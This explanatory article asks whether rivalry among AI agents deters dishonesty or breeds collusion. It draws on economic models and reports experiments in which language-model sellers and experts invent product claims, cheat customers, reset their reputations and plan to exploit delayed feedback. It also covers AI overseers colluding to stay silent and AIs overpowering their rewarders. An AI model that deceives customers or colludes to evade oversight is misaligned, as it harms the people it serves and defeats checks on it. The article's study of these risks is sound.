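# Competition among advanced AI systems as a safety mechanism: does rivalry reduce dishonesty or encourage collusion?

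## The claim that rivalry keeps AI systems honest, and the worry that rivals will collude

Competition among AI systems is one proposed way to keep them honest with their users. In ordinary markets, a firm that promises more than it delivers tends to lose customers to a firm that keeps its word. Some economists and writers expect similar pressure to act on AI systems that sell services, give advice or run part of a business. Others expect that capable systems would find it more profitable to collude against their customers than to compete for them.

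The sellers in such a market may be AI model providers, other firms, or AI agents acting for either. An AI agent today is usually a program that uses a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, to choose actions over many steps, such as setting prices or writing offers. Dishonesty here means misrepresentation, including overpromising, in which a seller makes a claim about a product or service that the seller has grounds to know is false or inflated.

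Much research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its users or owners want, tries to make a single system trustworthy. Rivalry is appealing partly because it might protect customers even if no system in the market deserves trust, as long as each one gains by serving them better than the others do or by exposing the others' dishonesty.

### Hanson's argument from the economics of agency

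The economist Robin Hanson claimed that rivalry keeps AI systems honest as part of a broader argument about a slow catastrophe described by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In Christiano's scenario, machines become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. Corporations chase measured profit, police forces drive down complaints, and investors end up with advisers who manipulate them into thinking their money has had an impact. There may be no single moment when people agree that things have gone wrong.

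Hanson (2019) answered in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this is a story about bad agents, and that economists have long studied bad agents. Economists use "agent" to mean anyone paid to help someone else, the principal. Agents can earn an "agency rent", a gain beyond the pay needed to hire them, when neither the principal nor other possible agents can see everything they know and do.

Hanson thinks that losses to imperfect agents grow roughly in proportion to the value of what the agents do, so people still come out ahead as AI agents improve. As Hanson reads it, Christiano's argument requires losses to outgrow gains by so much that people end up far worse off than before, and Hanson knew of no support for that in the literature. Economists typically model agents as perfectly rational, which he takes to mean infinitely smart, and rents in those models are usually modest. He gives the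 example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who must hire people to manage a kingdom, and says it is far from obvious that the child does worse as the candidates get smarter.

Hanson also lists what does make agents harder to manage: hidden information and hidden actions, noisy results, impatience and aversion to risk, principals who can threaten extreme outcomes, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can easily coordinate. Intelligence is not on the list, but his reassurance still depends partly on how easily AI agents can coordinate. AI agents are easy to copy, so any one of them should be easy to replace, which helps Hanson's case. But copies of one model might also coordinate more easily than human employees do. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe how an agent facing a near-copy of itself could reason that the copy will probably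 make the same choice, and cooperate for that reason. If AI agents behave like that, they would meet Hanson's condition of easy coordination and be harder to manage.

Robin Hanson doubts that rival AI systems will collude, at least on a grand scale. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson (2022) called it quite implausible that all advanced systems would merge into one and so defeat the checks that competition provides. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears*, Hanson (2023) also argued that suppliers monitor and test their AI systems closely because they are legally liable for the damage those systems cause. In a passage that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted as *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023), he concedes that competition sometimes leads firms to cheat customers in ways customers cannot see, but he considers such cases rare.

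### What the agency models leave out

Stuart Armstrong (2019), an AI safety researcher, discussed the example of the child monarch in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*. Richard III, the "protector" of Edward V of England, deposed him and then probably killed him. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest, and the ten-year-old king Athitayawong of Ayutthaya lost his throne to his main administrator after 36 days. Armstrong thinks economists rarely deal with such cases because they study settings where strong institutions punish gross betrayal. Hanson's conclusion therefore assumes that institutions or rivals will stop AI agents from abusing their power.

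A commenter under Armstrong's post objected that the examples suffer from selection bias, because adult rulers lost their thrones too and only a difference in rates would show that the gap in ability was the cause. The objection seems right about the kings, but it doesn't affect Armstrong's main point. If rents stay modest because rivals keep agents in check, then the modest rents in the economics literature are not evidence that AI rivals will do the same.

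Most of the models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that a court will enforce any contract they sign. Very few include a principal who reasons less well than the agent, as a person dealing with a very capable AI system ordinarily would. Small changes in a model's set-up can change its conclusions a lot. A rent includes only what the agent takes while doing its job, and Christiano's scenario can happen with rents of ordinary size, provided they accumulate until machines hold most of the influence.

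Another commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out a separate weakness in the argument from "infinitely smart" agents. A model in which everyone is perfectly rational has no variable for intelligence, so it cannot show what happens when intelligence rises. Hanson puts the burden of argument on whoever claims that AI differs radically from the agents economists know. That is a fair default for small gaps in ability, but the literature offers very little to support it for large ones.

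Economists have since built some of the missing models, with mixed results for Hanson. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some machines tend to copy themselves faster than one for one. When buyers cannot perfectly distinguish these from sound machines, the fast copiers invade the population in every stable equilibrium and human consumption falls to zero. This outcome is as bad as any Christiano described, and it results from imperfect detection even though the price system works.

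Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, reaches a milder conclusion. A firm hands its AI agent a fixed computing capacity A. The agent puts part of it into useful work and diverts the rest, b, to an unauthorised task that raises some score the owner does not care about, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem behind it. The agent chooses b to maximise

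m × Π(A − b) + f(b)

where Π is the firm's profit, f is the score, and m is the share of profit that the firm can expect to keep after allowing for the risk of an economy-wide loss. It stops diverting at the point where one more unit would cost as much in expected profit as it would add to the score.

Prices restrain the agent indirectly. When agents across the economy divert more, useful AI work becomes scarce, firms want fewer workers to go with it, and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable at the margin, so the agent has more reason to do it. But Pinter also assumes that diversion raises the probability of the common loss, which cuts profits but does not affect the agent's score. This weakens the restraint, and the economy can then settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. In an extension, Pinter puts many firms' agents under one controller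 and finds that diversion may rise or fall, so coordination among agents does not always hurt the principals in this model.

Prices can influence the agent in Pinter's model only if it values the firm's profit to some degree. The agent misuses its owner's resources but never lies to a customer. Competition can encourage honesty towards customers only if someone finds out about the lies.

### Brin's proposal: set AI systems to report on one another

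In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), the physicist and science-fiction novelist David Brin argues that the only method that has ever restrained powerful people, however imperfectly, is setting them against one another in arenas with rules, such as markets, science, democracy, sports and courts. He expects that soon only AI systems will be quick enough to catch other AI systems cheating or lying, so he advises getting them "competing, even tattling or whistle-blowing on each other".

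Using rivalry to keep AI systems honest requires that each system be identifiable, so Brin wants every highly capable system to keep a registered identity in a specific piece of hardware, which he calls a Soul Kernel. Customers and rival systems could query it to verify which system they are dealing with, and refuse to do business with any that fails the check. A system that exposes another's misconduct would earn memory, processing power or access to physical resources. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) added that systems which grow and still behave well might earn the right to reproduce by splitting into smaller entities of a size that keeps the competition fair, though he called this part tricky. He also agreed with a reader that competitive games need rules and referees.

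Brin argues from human history, but the analogy is weak in an important respect. Human rivals such as two lawyers are already separate people, whereas two AI systems may be copies of one model or share an owner. Brin has come to see keeping AI systems separate as the hard part. In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he expects AI systems to grasp the idea of separate units easily, but thinks they might find it problematic to keep the units apart so that they "truly and sincerely compete". He hopes they will judge the effort worthwhile because open competition has out-produced hierarchy in human societies, but he offers no mechanism to make them do so.

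Brin also declines to specify how accusations between AI systems would be judged. Rewarding systems for denouncing rivals encourages false accusations as well as true ones unless someone can tell them apart, and Brin himself says humans will soon be too slow to follow what the systems are doing.

A harsher objection appears on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* The page compares this plan to a city of sociopaths nominally ruled by a few children, who pay informers from a treasure chest. The arrangement lasts until the sociopaths can take the chest. The objection concerns systems capable enough to overpower the people who reward them, and it has much less force for AI agents that still depend on customers for income. Eric Drexler, a researcher who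 has proposed building safe AI from many separate systems, disputes that systems that capable would act together.

### Being chosen as supplier and swaying a decision

Brin's examples mix two kinds of rivalry that protect people in different ways. Corporations mostly compete to be chosen as a supplier, while opposing lawyers compete to sway a single decision.

Rivalry between suppliers works through the threat of lost business. A customer who finds a translation service unreliable hires another one next time, which gives the service a reason to be reliable. But the customer has to discover the fault first, and by then has already paid for the work. The pressure also differs between suppliers in a chain. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one company that provides a language model and several firms that compete to sell products built on it. Competition generally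 led those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The language model's provider could still invest too little, because others receive part of the value that its safety work creates.

Rival advisers can correct each other before any harm occurs. A judge hears both lawyers before ruling, so if one misstates the evidence, the other can point it out. Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a similar arrangement with AI, such as a doctor consulting models from competing providers about the same patient. They argue that several models, each misaligned in its own way, can in equilibrium serve the user about as well as a perfectly aligned one. This can help even if the doctor keeps using every provider.

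Competition for customers can easily exist without second opinions, and vice versa. When a hospital signs a three-year contract with a single AI provider, providers compete hard for the contract, but the hospital gets no second opinion afterwards. Someone who puts the same question to two free chatbots gets a second opinion, but neither chatbot's owner loses a sale.

The effect of rivalry between suppliers depends on when customers can judge the product. Economists distinguish search goods, which a buyer can assess before paying, from experience goods, which a buyer can assess only by using them. A buyer can check the length of a subscription in advance, but learns whether a coding agent writes programs that run only soon after hiring it. Much expert advice is a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even afterwards. A patient who recovers does not know whether the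 treatment was necessary, and an investor who loses money may have had good advice and bad luck.

The threat of lost business is weak for credence goods, because customers cannot punish a misrepresentation they never discover. Hanson's rare cases of invisible cheating are of this type, and they may not stay rare, because much of what people ask AI systems for is advice. These customers need someone competent to point out the misrepresentation, and a rival seller often has both the knowledge and the motive to do so.

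### Collusion on prices and collusion on silence

Rivals collude when they act together in ways that benefit them and harm their customers. The familiar example is keeping prices high, but rivals can also agree, openly or tacitly, not to expose each other's false claims.

High prices hurt customers but don't defeat the argument that rivalry keeps sellers honest. Two AI providers that both charge double may still describe their products accurately and point out each other's errors. Each also loses more when a customer leaves, which could even strengthen its reason to keep its promises. The argument fails if rivals stay silent about each other's false claims, because customers were relying on them for correction. This silence does the most damage with credence goods, where customers have no other way to learn the truth. The problem extends beyond markets. Hammond and colleagues point out that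 many promising methods for making AI safe, including some in which AI systems help oversee others, also rely on the systems not cooperating.

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another, can help show when rivals would keep silent about each other's dishonesty. Suppose two sellers, A and B, have both inflated their claims, and each knows the other has. Each month, each seller either stays silent or exposes the other. The numbers below are invented profits, with A's listed first.

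| | B stays silent | B exposes A |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| **A exposes B** | 14, 2 | 5, 5 |

If B stays silent, A earns 14 by exposing B and 10 by staying silent. If B exposes A, A earns 5 by exposing B too and 2 by staying silent. A therefore does better by exposing B whatever B does, and the same holds for B. This makes mutual exposure a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Both would earn twice as much if both stayed silent, but either could then add 4 to its profit by exposing the other.

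The table also describes price competition if "stays silent" is replaced with "keeps the price high" and "exposes" with "undercuts". The sellers face the same temptation. The competitive benchmark is the price at which neither seller could gain by changing its own price in a single round, and economists call any higher price supra-competitive.

Sellers usually meet more than once. In a repeated game, where the same players face each other many times and can react to earlier moves, A might stay silent for as long as B does and expose B every month after a breach. B would then gain 4 in the month it broke the silence and lose 5 in every month that followed. Whether B benefits from breaking the silence depends on the discount factor δ, which measures, from 0 to 1, how much next month's profit counts relative to this month's. If δ is 0.9, the future losses are equivalent to losing 45 today, so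 B stays silent, but if δ is 0.2, they are equivalent to losing only 1.25, so B breaks the silence to gain 4.

Two patient sellers can both stay silent, but if each expects the other to attack, they will keep exposing each other every month. That is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and the theory alone does not determine which equilibrium a pair of AI agents would reach. Repetition also helps customers, because it lets them punish a seller by taking their business elsewhere.

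Economists call collusion explicit when rivals reach an understanding by communicating. Tacit collusion requires only that each rival expects the others to react in a certain way, as when each side stays silent until the other speaks. Hammond and colleagues warn that this distinction may not hold for AI agents, which can communicate in ways very unlike humans. They add that agents might learn to collude because it benefits them, whether or not their developers intended it.

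The table rests on the assumption that both sellers have something to hide. A seller whose claims are accurate can expose a rival without fear of being exposed in return. The rival would need some other threat, such as a price war, to keep that seller quiet.

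## How the loss of customers punishes broken promises

A seller can save money by breaking a promise. A coding service, for example, might promise to test every program it delivers and then skip the tests. The prospect of losing customers deters this only if keeping them is worth more than the money saved. The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler worked out this condition in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), and Carl Shapiro developed it in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983).

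### The price at which honesty pays

Suppose a seller charges a customer p each month. Delivering what it promised costs the seller H, and delivering a cheaper substitute costs L. In any month when the seller cheats, the customer finds out with probability q and leaves for good. As before, δ is the discount factor.

An honest seller earns p − H every month, and that stream of profit is worth (p − H)/(1 − δ) today. Cheating for one month adds H − L to the month's profit. But with probability q it also destroys all profit from the next month on, which is worth δ(p − H)/(1 − δ). Honesty therefore pays if

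H − L ≤ q × δ(p − H)/(1 − δ)

which rearranges to

p ≥ H + ((1 − δ)/(δq)) × (H − L)

A seller that plans to cheat every month until someone notices faces the same threshold.

If H = 10, L = 4 and δ = 0.8, cheating saves 6. If the customer always notices, the price must reach 11.5 to keep the seller honest. The honest seller then earns 1.5 a month, and its future profits are worth exactly the 6 it would save by cheating. If the customer notices only a quarter of the time, the price must reach 16. The table gives this minimum price for other values.

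| | Always noticed | Noticed half the time | Noticed a quarter of the time | Noticed one time in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **δ = 0.95** | 10.32 | 10.63 | 11.26 | 16.32 |
| **δ = 0.8** | 11.50 | 13.00 | 16.00 | 40.00 |
| **δ = 0.5** | 16.00 | 22.00 | 34.00 | 130.00 |

In every cell, the price is above 10, the cost of honest service. A seller that only covers its costs loses nothing when a customer leaves, so the threat of losing customers keeps a seller honest only if it earns a profit on them, and price competition tends to remove that profit. A rival can offer the same promise for 10.5. Customers who accept will get the cheap substitute, because at that price their future business is worth less to the rival than the 6 it saves by cheating them.

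Klein and Leffler answer that customers who understand the seller's costs will see a price of 10.5 as a warning and keep paying 11.5. The margin then attracts new sellers, who compete it away by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as a brand name. In Shapiro's version, new sellers offer good products at a loss until customers know them, and the later margin repays that loss. Sellers make only ordinary profits over their lifetimes, but an established seller would still lose its margin if customers left. Both versions require customers to know enough about costs to tell whether a low price is a bargain or a sign that the seller will break its promise.

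### Does competition destroy the margin?

Rachel Kranton's *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality* (2003) models firms that cut prices to win one another's customers. This competition can push the price below the level at which honesty pays, and there may then be no equilibrium in which firms produce high quality.

Johannes Hörner came to nearly the opposite view in *Reputation and Competition* (2002). In his model, customers can't tell exactly how hard a firm has tried, because even a careful firm sometimes has bad luck. After a long run of good results, they become convinced that the firm is good and would normally forgive a failure, which tempts the firm to relax. But when firms compete, customers can go elsewhere and do so after a failure, so even a firm with an excellent record has to keep trying.

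The two results are compatible because rivalry changes both q and the price in the reputation condition. A customer who discovers a broken promise can punish the seller only by leaving, so q must be the probability that the customer both notices and leaves. Suppose that customers of the seller above always notice, but only a quarter leave, because the rest have no good alternative. The seller then needs a price of 16 to stay honest. If a comparable rival arrives and every cheated customer switches to it, a price of 11.5 is enough. But if the same rival drives the price down to 11, the seller will still cheat.

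Whether an extra rival makes sellers more honest depends on how much customers care about a seller's record compared with its price. This is an empirical question that experiments can help answer.

### Experiments with human buyers and sellers

*Pricing and Trust* (Huck, Ruchala and Tyran, 2007) separated the effect of buyers' freedom to leave a seller from the effect of price competition. The 288 participants, mostly students, traded for 30 rounds in groups of four buyers and four sellers. Each round, a buyer could take a safe item of known quality or order a good whose quality the seller chose afterwards. High quality cost the seller 30 points and low quality cost 5, so cheating always saved 25 points per order. A buyer who paid p earned 85 − p from a good product and 60 − p from a bad one, compared with 20 from the safe item. Everyone could see each seller's full record.

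In half of the groups, buyers chose their seller, and in the other half a computer assigned one at random each round. Separately, the experimenters either let sellers set any price from 40 to 85 or fixed the price at 55. Nine groups played under each of the four combinations.

| | Average asking price | Buyers who ordered | Orders filled with high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assigned seller, free prices** | 59.60 | 36% | 60% |
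| **Assigned seller, fixed price** | 55.00 | 51% | 73% |
| **Chosen seller, free prices** | 47.06 | 85% | 80% |
| **Chosen seller, fixed price** | 55.00 | 90% | 94% |

Letting buyers choose their seller raised quality by about 20 percentage points under either price rule, as Hörner's argument would suggest. Price competition among sellers undid part of this gain, lowering quality from 94% to 80%, as Kranton feared. The evidence for the fall is somewhat weaker, since it comes from nine groups on each side of the comparison and a one-sided test with a p-value of 0.031.

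The profit margins help explain this. In the second half of the free-price game with chosen sellers, the average sale price was 40.76, which left an honest seller 10.76 per order. Cheating a buyer was then worth more than two rounds of honest trade with that buyer, compared with exactly one round at the fixed price of 55.

When buyers could choose freely, they bought from the cheapest seller 85% of the time and from the seller with the best record only 58% of the time, so they did not treat a low price as a warning. Honest sellers earned no premium in these markets. Those who delivered high quality charged slightly less than those who cheated (42.42 against 44.35).

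Buyers still earned more with free prices, averaging 1,058 points compared with 831 at the fixed price, even though a fifth of their orders turned out badly. A market can therefore be good for customers while its sellers lie fairly often, provided that a bad purchase does limited damage. That condition seems reasonable for a cheap appliance but much less so for a medical diagnosis.

The feedback in this experiment was unusually good, but choice among sellers may work with less. Huck and colleagues mention an earlier study of theirs in which it worked even when buyers could rely only on their own memories, as long as each seller kept a recognisable label.

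### When customers cannot judge the service

Buyers in that experiment always learned what they had bought. In *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter studied markets in which customers learn less. Each customer has a large or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the expert can tell which. An expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small one. Customers who enter the market pay the expert whether or not the problem is solved, and gain 10 if it is. They can instead stay out and receive 1.6.

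An expert can cheat in three ways. Undertreatment means giving the cheap treatment for a large problem, overtreatment means giving the expensive one for a small problem, and overcharging means billing for a treatment the expert never gave. An undertreated customer finds out, because the problem is still there, but someone who was overtreated or overcharged may never know.

If selfish experts compete on price in this game, the price of the expensive treatment falls to 3, half of what it costs them to provide. They therefore always give the cheap treatment, which leaves large problems unsolved. Four customers and four experts then share 12 points a round, when honest treatment would have produced 24. In this extreme case of the margin problem, competition lowers the price so far that an honest expert would make a loss on the expensive treatment.

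Dulleck and colleagues tried several remedies with human players. They let customers recognise experts from round to round or verify which treatment they had received, or they made experts liable, so that an expert had to solve the customer's problem. Only liability worked well. Competition lowered prices and increased trade but did little for efficiency without liability.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, ran the same kind of market, always with four experts and four customers, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Some experts received no particular goal. Others were told to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, or to maximise the joint payoff.

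In single-round markets, customers mostly refused to deal with experts who were free to cheat. They took part only when experts who cared about the joint payoff set very low prices. When experts were liable, every customer took part, but experts without a fairness or joint-payoff goal still overcharged when they could.

Erlei and Meub also ran 15 markets for each condition, each lasting 16 rounds. Prices fell, and in the markets with self-interested experts almost all customers were taking part by the fourth round. The experts did not become honest. The table compares their rates of undertreatment with those of the human experts studied by Dulleck and colleagues, who also faced competition.

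| | Humans | GPT-5.1, no goal | GPT-5.1, own payoff | GPT-5.1, fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts anonymous** | 73% | 99.8% | 100% | 1.7% |
| **Experts recognisable** | 64% | 86.7% | 100% | 4.6% |
| **Anonymous, treatment verifiable** | 53% | 100% | 97% | 0.2% |
| **Recognisable, treatment verifiable** | 36% | 99.4% | 100% | 2.3% |

Human experts cheated less when customers could recognise them, and even less when customers could verify the treatment. With GPT-5.1, the instruction given to the experts mattered far more than either, partly because customers looked at how low the prices were and ignored what they implied about an expert's incentives. As a result, customers kept returning to experts who had cheated them. They also crowded towards the cheapest offer, so when experts had no set goal, each active expert served about three customers on average, roughly twice as many as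 in the human markets.

Reputation seemed to hurt some customers. With self-interested experts, the four customers together earned $55 when they could recognise experts and $160 when they could not. They would have had $102 if they had stayed out of the market. With experts who had no set goal, the effect reversed, and customers earned $184 when they could recognise experts and $103 when they could not.

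These incomes call for some caution. In the $184 case, the whole market earned about $20 a round, well above the $12 it should have earned if every customer had received the cheap treatment. Either most customers found the few experts who treated them properly, or the income and undertreatment figures measure slightly different things.

Honest experts who maximised the joint payoff charged so little that they lost money on average when treatments could not be verified, which a real business could not sustain for long. Fair-minded experts did better, and when treatments could be verified they earned more than selfish ones. But every market had experts of a single type, so the results don't show whether a fair expert would survive alongside three selfish ones.

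### Deposits that make false claims expensive

When the threat of losing future business is too weak to keep a seller honest, a warrant can add an immediate penalty. A warrant is a deposit that the seller stakes on a claim and forfeits if the claim is shown to be false. Suppose the seller in the first example stakes W and its future profits are worth nothing. Honesty pays if q × W is at least H − L. The deposit must be at least 6 if customers always catch the false claim and at least 24 if they catch it a quarter of the time. This condition doesn't depend on the price, so a warrant can keep a seller honest even after competition has removed its profit margin.

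Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested warrants in a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds, and the researchers ran each condition five times. Sellers chose each product's true quality and its advertised quality. The platform fixed the price at 8 for products advertised as high quality and 3 for those advertised as low quality, so sellers could not compete on price.

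| Listing | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| **High quality, honest description** | 4 | 4 |
| **Low quality, honest description** | 1 | 1 |
| **Low quality, advertised as high** | 6 | −4 |
| **Same false listing, with a warrant that the buyer challenges** | −2 | 3 |

A false listing earns more than either kind of honest listing. The advantage grows over a whole round because low-quality products are cheaper to make. A seller's budget of 18 covers nine false listings, which earn 54, or four honest high-quality ones, which earn 16.

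In one version of the market, buyers could only rate sellers up or down. In the other, sellers could also stake 8 on a claim of high quality, and a buyer could pay 1 to challenge it. High quality costs a seller 2 more than low quality, so staking money on a false claim stops being profitable once buyers challenge more than a quarter of these false claims. Buyers have good reason to challenge them, because a successful challenge earns 7 after the fee.

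With ratings alone, buyers bought an average of 45.8 falsely described products per run, about 13% of all sales. With warrants, the number fell to 14.0, or 3%. Buyers' total gains nearly doubled, from 776 to 1,485, and sellers' profits rose from 1,234 to 1,625 because they made more high-quality goods. But another count in the paper gives 131.6 false listings per run under ratings alone, or 26% of everything listed. That is hard to reconcile with 45.8, so the direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size.

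The ratings-only market was also a poor test of whether losing customers deters lying. Buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, so no seller ever lost a sale because of a bad rating. Sellers did not know this, because they had been told in their instructions that a better rating might attract more buyers. A seller who understood the market would have lied about every product. Most listings were honest, which must therefore reflect GPT-4o's own tendencies or its mistaken belief that ratings mattered.

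A seller that understood the market would also have left the warrant off its false listings, because buyers would have accepted those listings without one. Warrants separate honest sellers from dishonest ones only if buyers reject claims of high quality that lack a warrant. Lei and colleagues show that this can be an equilibrium, because attaching the warrant costs honest sellers nothing and dishonest sellers cannot afford to copy them.

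Lei and colleagues also posted messages to sellers about financial trouble. When the message described higher platform fees, warrants reduced false sales to zero. When it described competitors cutting prices, buyers still bought 8.0 false products per run with warrants and 9.8 without. The researchers conclude that price wars weaken warrants. This conclusion is shaky because the results varied a lot between the five runs and prices in the simulation never changed. Warranted markets with no such message also had more false sales (14.0) than those with the price-war message.

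### Penalties based on customer complaints

TruthMarketTwin's platform had access to the true quality of every product and could settle a challenge at once. A real marketplace usually has only complaints to go on, some of them mistaken. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty for this situation in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* and tested it on four models: Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

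In their market, 30 merchants wrote listings for products from real brand catalogues. Each merchant saw its rivals' listings and some of the product's true features, and could add claims of its own. When merchants were told both to be honest and to win at all costs, between 43% and 93% of the claims they added were false, depending on the model and on which of six wordings of the honesty instruction it received. When a language-model buyer compared an honest listing with one for the same product that contained false features, it chose the one with false features at least 80% of the time in nearly every test.

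In the main experiments, the researchers kept the number of merchants fixed but varied how many products the merchants had in common. Merchants with distinctive products invented almost no product features, but invention rose sharply when several merchants sold the same thing. Of the three studies with language-model sellers, this one comes closest to measuring the effect of competition itself, and lying increased with competition. This makes sense because a merchant whose true features match its rivals' can stand out only by claiming extra ones.

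The platform gives each merchant a reputation r between 0 and 1, which buyers take into account. Reputation recovers slowly by itself, and each round the platform subtracts a penalty

P = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the share of customers who complain and c sets the overall severity. The platform ignores complaints up to the level τ, about 7.5% in the experiments, because honest sellers attract some mistaken complaints. The term λr makes the penalty heavier for sellers with good reputations. Customers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so each lie produces fewer complaints, and the penalty per complaint has to rise to compensate. With λ at about 3.6, excess complaints cost a top-rated seller 4.6 times as much reputation as they would cost a seller at the bottom.

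Honest sellers kept all of their sales when the rule ignored background complaints, compared with 91% under a penalty proportional to complaints and 96% under three standard reputation formulas. Customers also benefited, partly because dishonest sellers sold less once their ratings dropped. The loss of customers can thus protect the public even if no seller changes its behaviour, because business moves to more honest sellers.

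The penalty alone had almost no effect on how much the merchants made up. They cut back only when, after each fall in their score, software inserted a short reminder to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have caused the fall. The reminder did not mention honesty. When merchants also kept a memory of the reminder, the share of false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that had made up the most, Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

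Telling merchants the rule in advance worked much less well. They discussed it in their reasoning but still invented about half of the claims they added. The reputation condition identifies when honesty is profitable, but an agent also has to connect its falling sales with its earlier lies, and these models often failed to do that without help. The models, like GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, date from 2024 and 2025. More capable agents may make the connection unaided, but they may also be better at working out when lying is safe.

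### Late ratings, last rounds, new names and hidden faults

Slow feedback lets a seller cheat several times before anyone reacts. If customers always learn the truth but only after three months, the seller in the first example can save 6 in each of those months by cheating, and the lowest honest price rises from 11.5 to about 15.7. Lei and colleagues asked their GPT-4o sellers each round whether they would act dishonestly while ratings were delayed, and the sellers answered yes 16% of the time. When asked about the market's opening, before buyers had any records to consult, the sellers chose to exploit the buyers' ignorance 43% of the time.

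Reputation gives a seller no reason to keep its promises in the final round, because it has no future sales to lose. If everyone knows that round 16 is the last, customers expect to be cheated in that round whatever the seller did before, so keeping promises in round 15 doesn't win the seller any later sales either. The same reasoning applies to round 14 and every round before it.

People reason less ruthlessly than this. In Huck and colleagues' experiment, quality stayed high until the last round or two and then collapsed. Lei and colleagues cite research on eBay that found negative feedback rises by 44% before sellers leave the site. Their own sellers all said they would switch to low quality if the current round were the last, but the question was rather leading, as it offered only two answers and one of them mentioned maximising profit.

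An uncertain end date does less harm than a known one. If a market has a 10% chance of closing each month, the seller's discount factor effectively falls from 0.8 to 0.72, and the lowest price that keeps the seller honest rises only from 11.5 to about 12.3. An AI agent that its operator will replace next month has little future business to lose, but the operator may stay in business for years and will have reason to protect its reputation if customers hold it responsible for the agent's broken promises.

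A seller that can return under a new name escapes the punishment unless starting again is expensive. If a fresh start costs F, the seller has reason to stay honest only if δ × q × F is at least H − L. In the running example, F must be at least 7.5 when customers always notice cheating and 30 when they notice it a quarter of the time. In Shapiro's model, new sellers pay this cost by selling at a loss until customers trust them.

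TruthMarketTwin let sellers wipe their records for free from a certain round on, and sellers did so an average of 10.6 times per run, or about once each. Copying an AI agent and giving it a new name costs almost nothing, which is a good argument for something like Brin's registered identities. Without them, customers could protect themselves only by distrusting every newcomer, which would hurt the honest ones.

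The hardest case is a fault that nobody can detect. As q approaches zero, the lowest honest price rises without limit. In the example, when customers notice one lie in twenty, that price is already 40, four times the cost of honest service. Ratings do not solve this because they record whether customers were pleased, and a confident wrong answer can please them.

Yang and colleagues' penalty has the same weakness. Suppose 5% of satisfied customers complain by mistake, so the platform allows a complaint rate of up to 7.5%. If only 7.5% of misled customers complain, a merchant that deceives everyone stays within the limit and pays no penalty. Warrants and liability also depend on detection, since someone has to challenge the claim or go to court.

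## How rival advisers correct one another

A rival adviser can expose a false claim that the customer would have missed. But a rival helps only if it has an incentive to reveal the truth and the customer can tell a sound correction from a false accusation.

### Evidence that one side would rather hide

Correction is easiest when the listener can check the evidence. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied this case in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). In their model, an interested party can withhold information but cannot falsify it.

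Even without a rival, a seller may have reason to disclose the truth. A buyer who hears nothing about a used car's mileage can assume the worst, so the seller of any car but the worst does better by showing the figure. This works only if the buyer knows that the seller has a figure to show and would hide a bad one, because an unsuspecting buyer doesn't treat silence as a bad sign and overpays.

Sellers with opposed interests can also protect an unsuspecting buyer. Suppose the makers of two drugs hold the same trial report, and a doctor is about to prescribe the worse drug. The maker of the better drug can win the sale by showing the doctor the report. This works even if the doctor doesn't know what either company wants, as long as, for every mistake the doctor might make, some informed party would prefer the right decision. Milgrom and Roberts found that without such opposed interests, competition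 is generally not enough to protect a naive listener. For example, if the report shows that patients did best with no drug, neither maker has a reason to share it.

### When another adviser adds information

Advisers often decide what to find out as well as what to pass on. Economists study this with models of Bayesian persuasion, in which a "sender" commits to a test before knowing its result, and a "receiver" who understands the test acts on that result.

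*Emergent Alignment via Competition* gives a courtroom example in which a defendant is guilty with probability two thirds. The judge receives a payoff of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and acquits if guilt and innocence seem equally likely. The defence lawyer gains only from acquittals and the prosecutor only from convictions. A defence lawyer acting alone would choose a test that reports "innocent" for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. A judge who hears "innocent" then thinks guilt is 50% likely and acquits. A prosecutor acting alone would order no test, because the judge would convict without one.

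If the two biased lawyers ignore each other and the judge combines their contributions, the average result is 5/3, compared with 2 for a judge who is always right. Once the lawyers take account of each other, the prosecutor gains by ordering a test that catches the other half of the guilty, and the judge gets the full 2. Similarly, a user who consults two chatbots would get this benefit only if each provider takes the rival's answers into account when designing its own.

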